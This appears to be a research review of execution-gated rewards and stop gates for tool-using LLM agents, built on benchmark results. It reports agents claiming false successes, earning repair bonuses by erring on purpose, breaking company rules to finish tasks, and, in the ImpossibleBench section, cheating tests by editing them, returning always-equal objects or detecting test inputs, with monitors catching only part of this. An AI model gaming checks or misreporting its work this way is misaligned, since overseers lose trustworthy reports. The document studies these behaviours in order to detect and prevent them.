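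If credit for individual calls includes a bonus for repairs, an agent could earn the bonus by making a mistake on purpose and fixing it. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the bonus to a fraction of the penalty for the original error. If the penalty is 0.2 and the fraction is one half, the repair earns at most 0.1, so the agent still receives less reward than if it had made no mistake. A rule that gives failed calls no credit and repairs no special bonus doesn't need this limit.

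In tests on τ²-bench with an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 9.5 points higher than training on the final reward alone. A simpler scheme that kept the final reward and penalised only the first error came within 2.8 points of the full method. Both use a language model to identify errors, including choices such as ordering the wrong item, so the results reflect more than executability. They still support penalising a mistake while keeping the reward for finishing.

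Credit for calls may also need to be independent of the final answer. *FaithEyes* (2026) describes an agent that writes code to examine images. When the agent received a bonus for useful calls only if its final answer was correct, its average number of calls fell almost to zero and stayed there. Scoring the calls regardless of the answer prevented this collapse.

### When trying again is the wrong response

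The right response to a failed call depends on why it failed. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary faults, where the agent should repeat the call, from errors in the arguments, which it should correct. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. A rule that voids the run after any error would punish an agent for a server's brief outage, and would treat an honest report of a permission problem the same as a false claim of success.

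Agents often choose the wrong response to an error. After a temporary fault, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. Adding a note that described the failure and the next step to take raised success on tasks with visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for larger ones. A recovery rate therefore partly reflects how the surrounding software reports errors.

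The most dangerous case is an error message that follows an action which took effect or soon will. A rejected call usually changes nothing, but a payment request that times out may still go through. The agent sees the same timeout and the same empty ledger whether the request was lost or only delayed by an hour. It has to resend a lost request to finish the task, but resending a delayed one pays the customer twice.

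*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often nine recent models duplicate an action. When checking the records could show whether the original request had gone through, the strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they did so in 56 percent. Across the experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, so some apparent recoveries are false successes.

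Comparing final states catches a duplicate only if one occurs, so, as *RetryBench* (2026) points out, it can reward an agent that retried without good reason and was lucky. A better safeguard is a unique key on each request, which lets the service recognise and ignore a repeat. When Li made such keys available for every action, the agents used them in 98 percent of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent.

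## What happens when reward or stopping depends on verified execution

Knowing that a call failed helps only if a gate makes something depend on the result. The argument for gating has four premises:

1. Agents often believe or report that a subgoal is complete when it isn't.
2. Scores based on what agents say or plan inherit this error.
3. Search and training amplify the error by putting more budget, or more reinforcement, into whatever scored well.
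4. Software can check execution reliably and cheaply.

The conclusion is that credit should wait for the check.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, although the rates vary widely. Premise 2 holds for false successes, but intent-level scores still track progress well enough to improve many searches. Premise 3 holds for long chains of dependent steps, though the support is mostly calculation. It fails when subgoals are independent and a final check identifies the failed ones, and false acceptance can even help when one budget covers many tasks. Premise 4 still needs to be examined. The conclusion also depends on an unstated fifth premise, that waiting for the check does less harm than giving false credit. Requiring the check can block correct work, leave a model with nothing to learn from, or keep an agent busy on a task it can't finish.

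### Adding a penalty or multiplying by a check

An additive reward starts with a score for how sensible an action looks and subtracts a penalty if the execution check fails. A multiplicative reward multiplies that score by 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, so a failed action earns nothing.

For agents built on language models, the idea of multiplying usefulness by feasibility goes back to SayCan, a robot system presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn et al., 2022). For each skill on a fixed list, a language model estimates how likely the skill is to be a useful next step, and a learned value function estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at it from its current position. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two estimates. If someone spills a drink, fetching a vacuum cleaner might score 0.6 for usefulness but 0.02 for feasibility, because there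 isn't one nearby. Picking up a sponge might score 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.012 and 0.27, so the robot picks up the sponge.

Before the robot acts, SayCan's feasibility factor estimates how likely a skill is to succeed. This steers the robot away from skills that will probably fail, but it doesn't check afterwards whether, say, the sponge is in the gripper. A gate based on an effect check replaces the estimate with a value measured after the action, which is 1 if the action had its intended effect and 0 if it didn't.

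In the airline example, the two kinds of reward can differ. The agent has to cancel a booking before it can refund the fare, and a judge scores how much each action seems to advance the task.

| Action | Intent score | Check | Score minus 0.3 for a failure | Score times check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the fare now | 0.9 | Fails | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cancel the booking | 0.5 | Passes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

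The additive reward is higher for the refund that didn't happen. A penalty above 0.4 would reverse the order here, and a penalty above 1 would put every success above every failure. But no penalty solves the problem when training compares each attempt with its group's average and the whole group fails. If two failed attempts have intent scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the penalty lowers both equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged, so training reinforces the attempt that scored 0.9. A multiplicative reward gives both attempts 0, so training reinforces neither. Whether that is better depends on whether the intent score carried any information about progress.

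Published rewards can have the same property. One example is PROVE, the additive reward of Abdelaziz and colleagues. Suppose a task's reference solution is one refund call with two arguments, and an agent makes that call with the right amount but an invented booking number. The call fails, but by the published definitions and weights it still scores 1.08 out of a possible 1.3: 0.33 for validity, 0.5 for covering the required step, 0.2 for the tool's name and 0.05 for the correct amount. An agent that returned the money with one valid call to a different tool would score only 0.5. The correct refund call scores the full 1.3, so training still favours it over the failed one, but by a fairly small margin.

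*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that multiplying a bonus by the success score is the same as gating it on success when the score can only be 0 or 1. The two differ when success is a matter of degree. In that paper's experiments on shortening answers, paying the bonus only above a fixed quality threshold led to unstable training and overly short answers. Multiplying by the quality score avoided both problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also recommends a smooth gate, which multiplies bonuses for good behaviour by *f* · σ(*f*), where *f* is a correctness score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The multiplier is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a correct one.

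*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a correctness test with a second model's rating of how closely a solution resembled human work. Adding the two scores and multiplying them gave similar results on bug fixing, but very different results on code for a number puzzle, where models easily learned to cheat the test. The sum still rewarded a cheating solution, while the product fell to zero once the second model detected the cheating. Multiplication therefore matters most when an agent can get one part of the reward without the other.

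### What can wait for the check

| What waits | Airline example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to act | The software refuses a refund call until the agent has cancelled the booking | It tests preconditions, not effects |
| Credit for a step | The refund step earns its point once the ledger shows the payment | Someone has to write a check for each subgoal |
| The final reward | Bonuses for good conduct count only if the final database is right | Nearly every run earns zero on a hard task |
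| Permission to stop | The software sends the agent back to work until the ledger is right | An agent that can't finish uses up its budget |

A gate that controls whether an agent may act or stop also works on a model that has already been trained, because it changes the software around the agent. Gates that control credit change what a model learns or which branch a search ranks higher.

### How reliable and cheap the checks are

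Running a check can take almost no time or computation. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon et al., 2026) presents a gate for household robots that checks each plan in 0.008 milliseconds and uses no tokens. On a long chain of steps, a check may reduce total computation even if it uses more than an attempt does. Writing a check usually takes more effort than running it. The robot gate consists of about 250 lines of hand-written rules for a small set of actions, though a program recovered 14 of its 16 rules from logged actions.

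The reliability of rewards based on verified execution depends on the environment. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined websites that language models had generated for training agents. Before repairs, only 48.6 percent of the tasks were feasible. Even a perfect check of the final state would have returned a failure on the rest, whatever the agent did. Three rounds of automatic checks and repairs raised the feasible share to 90.7 percent.

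*Agent World Model* (2026), which also trains agents in artificial environments, found that code comparing database states before and after a run sometimes rejected successful runs because the environment had faults. Premise 4 is therefore fairly safe for a well-maintained database with clear rules, but weaker for environments that developers generate in bulk, where agents increasingly train.

### Gains in honest stopping

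Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, describes an agent that cannot declare success until a series of tests has passed. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the goal into a list of stages, each with a test that software can run.
2. An audit compares this plan with the goal and refuses to start if the plan seems to leave something out.
3. At each step, a new session reads the saved state, does one piece of work, runs the stage's test and records the result.
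4. The software marks the task as done only if every test on the path has run and passed. Otherwise the run eventually stops without claiming success.

Deng proves that such a system never reports a false success if three conditions hold. The tests must never pass wrongly, the software must not mark a task done in any other way, and the tests must together imply the goal. The proof follows directly from these conditions, so the difficulty is in meeting them. It also assumes that whatever a test checks stays true after the test passes. If an agent later undoes its own work, the system can report a false success unless all the tests run again at the end.

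The trial used 20 small coding tasks with easily missed requirements and 50 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Three models attempted each task five times with each of three systems, and a hidden test checked the results. Reflexion, one of the comparison systems, has the agent reflect on its failures and try again. StateFlow also moves through a series of stages but doesn't require a test to pass before it reports success.

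| Result, out of 1,050 runs | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed and reported | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| False success | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Completed but not reported | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Neither completed nor reported | 928 | 674 | 488 |

The paper's own table gives 85 for Goal-Autopilot's reported successes. Its breakdown by task type implies 80, which also makes the column add up.

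False successes fell from 25 percent of runs with StateFlow to 1 percent with Goal-Autopilot, and from 47 to 11 percent of reported successes. But the number of real, reported successes also fell, from 293 to 80, and Goal-Autopilot solved none of the SWE-bench tasks. Deng accepts this trade-off because someone can take over a stalled run, whereas a wrong patch reported as a success may be put into use.

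Goal-Autopilot had an audit and StateFlow did not, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the execution gate, although Deng argues that it does. The audit stopped 866 of Goal-Autopilot's runs before the agent took any action, so those runs couldn't end in a false success. Of the 184 runs that started, 10 (about 5 percent) ended in one. That is still well below 25 percent, but the audit may have let through mainly the easier tasks. In a pilot of 35 runs, the audit also blocked 7 that would otherwise have produced correct results. On the 20 small tasks alone, the difference in false successes between the two systems was small enough to be due to chance.

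Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested a gate on stopping without such an audit. Their agents had to reach a target count, such as finding 50 files in a software project that matched a description. An external verifier counted the distinct valid items, and the gate prevented a run from ending before that count reached the target. In a comparable replay of 336 telecom runs, Wang and colleagues found 164 correct endings when the surrounding software controlled stopping and 114 when the agent's own progress marker did.

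The gate made false reports of completion impossible, but it also prevented agents from stopping honestly. In one set of tasks, agents had a backlog of small data checks and repairs. Without the gate, 27 of 144 runs stopped early, which the paper defines as either asking the user for help or ending without claiming to have finished. With the gate, all 144 runs used their entire budget and none completed the task. Goal-Autopilot's design is better in this respect because its agents can stop as long as they don't claim success.

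### Gains in task success

Refusing to let an agent stop gives it no guidance on what to do next. Cai and colleagues compared three kinds of control software, using the same tasks, budgets and verifier. The gated version refused early stops, the third version also tracked progress, and the standard version did neither. The table combines results from three GPT models, each with two agent frameworks.

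| Task family | Standard | Gate on stopping | Gate and progress tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 43 of 216 (20%) | 55 of 216 (25%) | 157 of 216 (73%) |
| Data backlog | 0 of 144 | 0 of 144 | 50 of 144 (35%) |

The gate alone helped a little with finding files. The paper gives an interval for this effect for only one combination of model and framework, where the gain was 8.3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.8 to 22.2). Agents that the gate kept from stopping often resubmitted the same files, and the share of duplicate submissions rose in five of the six combinations.

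Progress tracking made a much larger difference, partly because the software itself removed duplicates, moved repeated searches on to pages the agent hadn't seen, and sent the agent back to unfinished items. In a test with GPT-4.1, removing duplicates alone did no better than the gate. Remembering search pages raised success to 44 percent, and the full version reached 72 percent. Cai and colleagues also tested agents with a general-purpose memory and no gate. With GPT-5.4, these agents found enough files in 72 percent of runs, about as often as agents with the full version. An accurate record of progress therefore seems to matter more here than blocking the agent from stopping.

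Stronger agents have the problem when tasks require more files. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks that required 50 files, but only three of nine that required 100. Telling them to keep a checklist did not change how many tasks they completed.

Bui and colleagues' robot gate checks earlier, before each action. It records where the robot is, what it has found, what it is holding, and what is open or switched on. If the robot tries to pick up a potato before finding one, the gate blocks the action and returns the reason, and a language model rewrites the rest of that subgoal. Across four models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions.

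The benefit depended on how the agent planned. For agents that wrote a plan in one go, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. For three planners that worked more carefully, it rose by 8.1, 4.1 and 1.6 points, increases that could all be due to chance. On a separate benchmark of 305 household tasks, the gate removed redundant steps and made small models' plans more executable, but it didn't change how often the plans achieved the goal. Rezaeian and colleagues also found in their plan-checking results that more executable runs did not consistently mean more finished tasks.

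The gate is also limited because it updates its record from each action's expected effect, not from a fresh observation. If the robot's grip slips and nothing reports it, the record will still show that the robot is holding the potato. The gate will then permit the next action based on the same error the agent is making. A comparison with a SayCan-style planner, which used the same rules to exclude infeasible actions, shows another limit. Its plans were valid by design but covered fewer of the objects that the tasks required.

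### Gates on rewards in training

Gates on training rewards often apply only to a bonus. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, trained a model to answer difficult questions by searching the web. They wanted it to keep trying new search terms, but a plain bonus for searching would have paid for pointless calls. A language model therefore scores the answer *y* as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. Before any penalties for bad formatting or repetition, the reward is

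*R* = 0.9*y* × (1 + min(0.005*N*, 0.15)),

where *N* is the number of tool calls. A wrong answer earns nothing, even after 30 calls. A correct answer earns 0.9 with no calls and 1.035 with 30 or more. A mostly correct answer with 30 calls earns 0.776, so extra effort can't make up for a worse answer.

The trained 9-billion-parameter model answered 59.8, 35.9 and 38.5 percent of questions correctly on three benchmarks, up from 51.1, 32.0 and 36.4 percent before training. These gains are weak evidence of the gate's effect, because both of the paper's ablations kept the gate. Halving the amount of text the model could take in lowered the scores to 22.8, 15.6 and 12.8 percent. Keeping all the old search results in view, instead of only the latest five, lowered them to 49.6, 30.0 and 31.6 percent. The gate also doesn't strictly verify execution, because it relies on a judge's view of the answer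 and counts calls whether or not they found anything.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) did remove the gate in *OpenReward*. They trained a model to decide which of two long answers was better, using search tools to check the facts. The model earned a bonus for choosing the right tools, but only if its final decision was correct. When the bonus no longer depended on a correct decision, the model searched far too much. With no bonus at all, it searched too little and its accuracy dropped noticeably. The gated bonus avoided both problems. The evidence on the ungated bonus covers how much the model searched, not how often it was right.

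Accuracy figures for gated and ungated rewards come from mathematics. In *H²R* (2026), a correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for good intermediate steps, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The model scored 45.65 percent with this hard gate, 41.30 percent with a softer one, and 39.13 percent with none. These percentages match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, so the differences may come from very few problems. Accuracy still rose as the gate got stricter, as expected if gating helps.

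### The nearest direct comparisons

No published experiment appears to have compared an intent-level reward with an execution-gated one while holding the model, tasks and budget fixed. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because the existing tests of execution gates also change the planning, memory or control software, so they don't isolate the gate's effect.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes closest. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter phone-operating agent four times on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in Android apps. The runs differed only in the source of the reward, which was either a set of rules that checked the phone's state or one of three language models acting as judges.

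| Source of reward | Accuracy of the source | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| State checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The agent trained on the state checker clearly did best, although that checker was only slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. If the same checker also graded the finished agents, part of that agent's lead may come from learning what the checker tests. The comparison also doesn't quite test the argument, because the judges probably saw more than the agent's words and all four rewards came at the end of a run.

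GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges overall, but when GPT-5.2 accepted a run, it was right 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for Qwen. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts did slightly better when each agent was represented by its best version from any point in training. This fits the view that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections, but the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

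*Agent World Model* compared three rewards for agents that change databases. A language model that read only the trajectory gave the weakest results. Code that compared database states did better, and a language model that also saw the code's output did best, at all three model sizes. Checking the state evidently helps, but these results don't support relying on a hard-coded check alone.

Other evidence suggests that intent-level signals, such as naming the right tool, deserve some credit. When Abdelaziz and colleagues removed the reward for valid calls, which depends partly on running each call, scores fell by 6.5 points in total, though the score on τ²-bench rose by 2.1. Removing the reward for naming the right tool lowered scores more, by about 9 points. These results come from one small model, and the parts of the reward overlap. Still, a strict gate would have withheld the tool-name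 reward from every failed call.

Another objection is that training may not need such careful rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to errors by the model that assigns rewards. It studies written answers that a judge grades against a rubric, and it does not separate the effects of different kinds of error. Random errors may do little harm, but if the judge consistently accepts confident false reports of success, an agent can exploit that. The AndroidWorld results are a reason for caution, since small differences in accuracy came with large differences in success.

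### When gates leave too little to learn from

As with voiding runs, the most serious objection to gating a training reward is that a weak agent rarely receives any reward to learn from. If it completes a task once in 100 attempts, 85 percent of groups of 16 attempts will contain no success. *What Broke & Why* supports gating but warns that too strict a gate on a very hard task recreates this "cold start".

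Developers can respond by checking more often. If software can confirm that the agent has found the booking, cancelled it and refunded the fare, it can reward the agent after each step. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* found that agents learned fastest, and ended with the highest success rate, when they earned frequent rewards based on the verified state of a working website. Agents rewarded only at the end did less well. Developers can therefore make rewards depend on verified execution and still give frequent feedback, provided someone can write checks for the intermediate steps.

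Another response is to use intent-level scores early in training and then phase them out. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tried this with agents that edit videos. A judge awarded points for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the results. When the weight on these points stayed constant, agents kept earning more of them after the 30th training update, but the quality of the finished videos fell. The researchers suggest that the agents overused the habits and ran short of budget for the task itself. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, only slightly above the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone. The gain may have been small because these agents succeeded often enough to learn from outcomes.

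How strict a gate should be depends on how often the agent succeeds. When it almost never succeeds, an ungated score may be all it can learn from, even if that score sometimes rewards failures. As successes become common, the ungated score adds less information and gives the agent more opportunities to cheat.

### Gains in budget

Gates don't reliably save budget, and a gate on stopping usually makes a run use more. The extra calls are worthwhile if they finish the task, but in the data backlog they finished none. Goal-Autopilot needed 13 runs per real success, compared with 3.6 for StateFlow, but the comparison depends on how much budget its blocked runs used. If the audit used none, only the runs that started should count, and Goal-Autopilot needed 2.3 of those per success, though all its successes came from the small coding tasks.

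Bui and colleagues report that when a step failed partway through a household task, their system recovered with an average of 1.18 calls to a language model, while systems that rewrote the whole plan needed 2.87 to 3.71. All of them recovered every time. Their system needed fewer calls mainly because it rewrote only the failed subgoal, while the gate checked the new steps. Over a whole task, though, the system used about seven times as many tokens as an agent that wrote a single plan.

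A gate can save more by filtering tasks before the agent attempts them. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) trained a model to predict whether an agent would succeed at a request using the stored instructions, or "skills", it had retrieved. With enough budget to run a fifth of the requests, choosing by this prediction kept 40 percent of the total reward, compared with 19 percent for a random choice. With enough budget for two-fifths, the figures were 61 and 41 percent. Like SayCan's feasibility score, this gate relies on a forecast, so it will reject some requests that the agent could have completed.

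Rewarding only correct results doesn't teach an agent to avoid unnecessary tool calls, because a correct answer gets the same reward after two calls as after seven. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models trained this way kept using tools they didn't need. Adding an efficiency term to the reward reduced the average number of tool-using turns in training from 6.83 to 2.77 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by about 1 percent for that model and rose by about 1 percent for a larger one. Developers who want agents to make fewer calls have to reward efficiency separately. If they also give that reward on failed runs, an agent can get it by giving up early.

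## Where executable steps still leave the task undone

The easiest gate to build tests whether calls ran, because the environment already returns an error when a call fails. But an agent can pass this test at every step and still leave the customer's problem unsolved.

### Valid calls that don't do the job

Advani describes many of the false successes in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, as runs in which agents read data without changing it, then claim to have finished. The evidence comes from a classifier trained to separate false successes from honest failures using only the sequence of calls. Listing payment cards, opening sent e-mail and fetching the same payment history several times were among the strongest signs of a false success. Repeated attempts to place an order pointed to an honest failure.

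All of those read calls can be valid, so an executability gate would pass a run of only these calls. An effect check would reject the run if the task required a change. However, Advani doesn't report how many false successes changed nothing, and compares false successes with honest failures rather than real successes. An agent that tries three times to place an order may simply be more likely to notice that the order failed.

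Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example from travel support. A guest asks for a quiet room, and the agent finds the booking and says it has added the request. At check-in, the guest discovers that the special requests field is still empty. ThinkingBox is a test environment that compares the records an agent leaves behind with the records the task requires. It usually ignores call order, because an agent may look things up in a different order or retry a failed lookup and still do the job.

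In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used ThinkingBox to test agents on 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted every task 20 times. The most successful, Claude Opus 5, completed 66.5 percent of its attempts. The researchers then counted how many of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models would have passed a weaker check.

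| What the weaker check requires | Failed attempts it accepts |
|---|---|
| A closing message that marks the task as done and asks no question | 84.9% |
| The same, plus at least one call to a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The same, plus no explicit error in the last tool reply | 67.2% |

Even the strictest of these checks wrongly accepts 67 percent of failed runs. If it also accepted all 41,827 real successes in the same set of runs, only 44 percent of the runs it accepted would be real successes.

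The check covers only the last reply, so these figures don't show that every call worked in two-thirds of the failures. In a separate analysis, Li and colleagues assigned each model's failures to the first of four categories that applied. On average, 79.9 percent contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. Another 2.9 percent lacked a required change, 7.0 percent ended with an incomplete or contradictory response, and in 10.3 percent the agent made a wrong change through calls that worked.

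A gate that checked every call might therefore catch most failures on these tasks. It would catch fewer than 80 percent if it checked only for invalid calls, since a search that finds nothing can be valid. It would also have to ignore errors that the agent repaired. Claude Opus 5 encountered an average of 1.7 tool errors per attempt, so many of its successes probably included at least one. The share of failures with a wrong change also differed by type of work, at 3.5 percent in travel and 29.9 percent in car insurance.

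In one insurance case, a customer asks for more time to pay an overdue $210. The agent confirms the customer's identity and sees that the customer has already had two extensions in 12 months, the most the company allows for this type of customer. It then grants a third, and no tool call returns an error.

If the extension tool had enforced the limit itself, the same call would have failed its preconditions and an executability gate would have stopped it. Such a gate can therefore catch more errors when the tools enforce more of the company's rules, though its reach depends only partly on this. Moving a rule from the agent's instructions into the tool is often easier than writing an effect check for every task.

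*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in Chinese, one of which was to file an alert if any of three employees had a contract ending before 31 December 2025. The run's only invalid call was the agent's first attempt to file the alert, which used an invalid value. The agent corrected the value, but it then treated 29 October as later than 31 December and left an employee out, so the valid call recorded the wrong information.

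Checks of the final state can also supply a training reward. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with ThinkingBox's check as the reward, and the model's success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent. They didn't train a second copy with a reward for valid calls alone, so the result doesn't show how much the stronger check contributed.

### Successes that break the rules

A run can leave exactly the right records and still be one that the company would not accept. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how common such corrupt successes are. They tested three models on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four trials per task, and examined the runs that the benchmark counted as successful. A run passed their gate only if it met six further conditions:

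- The agent's actions followed the company's rules.
- Its statements about those rules were correct.
- It did what it said it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions, or explained why it couldn't.

Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the researchers multiply all six by the benchmark's own verdict. A single violation therefore turns a success into a failure. The last column of the table gives the share of successes that became failures.

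| Model and domain | Completed | Completed with no violation | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The gate reverses the ranking of Kimi and Mistral in retail. It also makes consistent success much rarer. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completes in all four trials falls from 58 to 24 percent.

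GPT-5 gave the six verdicts after receiving the rules, the task's correct answer and the whole transcript. Language models are poor at spotting false successes, so these verdicts need checking. People confirmed 134 of 150 randomly chosen findings. For two kinds of error that involve an unnecessary or forbidden call, software compared the agent's calls with the expected ones and confirmed about 90 percent of those findings. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and agreed with 94 to 95 percent of them.

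These tests support the violations that GPT-5 found but don't show how many it missed, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs alongside those of its two competitors, and it came out best. That ranking may be correct, but if GPT-5 misread a rule both as agent and as judge, it wouldn't flag the resulting violation.

The 78 percent also includes successes in which the agent misstated rules or data, as well as those in which it did something forbidden. Such misstatements made up 55 percent of Mistral's airline violations, 65 percent of Kimi's and 35 percent of GPT-5's. Giving a customer the right refund with a wrong explanation is less serious than skipping an authorisation. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats all violations as equally serious, and suggest weighting them by risk.

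None of these runs is a false success in Advani's sense, since all of them earned the full reward. But the two percentages have different denominators, so a developer would have to count both kinds of bad run in the same set of runs to find their combined share.

The separation holds for whole runs but not for individual steps. In 19 percent of GPT-5's airline violations, its claims didn't match its actions, often because it promised to do something after the customer agreed and then made no tool call. Such a run can contain a hallucinated success on one step even if the final database is correct.

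Some of these cases result from the benchmark's design. The simulated customer sometimes confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message, so the agent can't carry it out, yet the task can still count as a success. Cao and colleagues also found tasks where the database check penalised a legitimate alternative that the conversation check accepted.

An effect check on the final state can't detect corrupt success, since every one of these runs passed it. Tools that enforce the company's rules would prevent some of the forbidden actions, but the database doesn't record whether an agent described the fare rules correctly, so a person or a language model still has to judge that.

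### Checks that accept the wrong result

An effect check can also read the right record but misinterpret it. In another *OfficePrism* task, a user back from leave asks an agent to turn off automatic e-mail replies. The agent picks the right account and tool, but sets the option to the text "False" instead of the logical value false. The software accepts the text without an error but treats any non-empty text as true, so the replies stay on.

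The agent then quoted the updated record as proof that it had finished. Reading the record back is normally good practice, but here both the agent and the user would see the word they expected. A check that compared values as text would also miss the error. Liu and colleagues caught it because their check also compares the type of each stored value.

Other checks leave part of the task untested. On 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the verdict does not depend on what the agent tells the user. An agent could cancel an order correctly, tell the customer that the cancellation had failed, and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this gap to keep most verdicts independent of a model's judgement. They also leave out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, which excludes many of the tasks for which a check would be hardest to write.

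Agents can also exploit a check on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions.

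GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. Agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They returned a special object that counted as equal to anything.
- They counted how often a test had called the program and changed the answer accordingly.
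- They wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned whatever the test wanted.

These models date from 2025, and few real tasks come with a test that contradicts the instructions, so the rates don't measure how often today's agents cheat. The experiments that varied the conditions are more useful. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but not from cheating in other ways.

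Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the cheating rate on impossible tasks from 33 to 38 percent. Search procedures that keep sending an agent back to the same verifier may carry the same risk, because feedback that helps the agent fix its work also gives it more information about what the verifier will accept.

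Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent on the short problems with contradictory tests, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the larger software tasks. A second language model that read the transcripts detected 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short problems, but 42 to 65 percent on the larger tasks.

An agent has fewer ways to cheat when its work is checked in a business database than when it is checked by a folder of tests. ThinkingBox hides the expected records from the agent and lets it change data only through the task's tools, so the agent can't edit a test or copy an expected value. It could still learn during training which kinds of change the check misses.

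### Effects that come late and actions that can't be undone

Some outcomes aren't known when the run ends. In one ThinkingBox task, a $745 mixer is stuck with a carrier 15 days after its delivery date, and nobody can say whether it will arrive. The benchmark therefore requires a support ticket with the status "on hold". The agent failed because it marked the ticket "solved".

Checking an interim record like this tests whether the agent has handled the case properly so far, but not whether the customer gets the mixer. A developer can check again later, as an airline might look for a bounced refund after a week, and correct the reward before training on the run. A search can't wait that long, so it has to choose its next step using the interim record and may build on a refund that later fails.

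Valid tool calls can also leave errors that an agent cannot undo. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) uses an environment in which software checks that the agent may use a tool and that its arguments are admissible, then makes the change, and nothing can restore an earlier state. The benchmark judges success by the final database, so an agent can pass every check on its calls and still fail the task.

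*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that deletes a database's backup before it has finished moving the database. When the move fails, there is no backup to restore. An effect check straight after the deletion would confirm that the backup was gone, as the agent intended. A precondition would have been more useful, such as a rule that blocks the deletion until software has compared the copy with the original. For irreversible steps, a strict precondition can therefore prevent harm that an effect check would only detect.

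Search has the same problem, because trying several branches means carrying out their actions. ThinkingBox gives every attempt a fresh copy of the records, and a company could do the same with a test copy of its own database. But it can't do this with a card payment or an e-mail to a customer. Such actions need a person's approval or have to wait until everything else in the search is settled.

### Cheap classifiers as a substitute

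When no program can check the result, a company can still choose which runs a person should review. Advani's word-pattern classifiers classify a run in about a millisecond, compared with about four seconds for a language model. The table shows how one of these classifiers would perform on 1,000 customer-service runs, with 70 false successes and 930 real ones, the same proportions as in the τ²-bench data.

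| Runs flagged for review | False successes among them | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 8 |

When 100 runs are flagged, half of the flags are false alarms. The flagged runs are still worth reviewing if each review takes a few minutes, but a reward based on the flags would be withheld from as many real successes as false ones.

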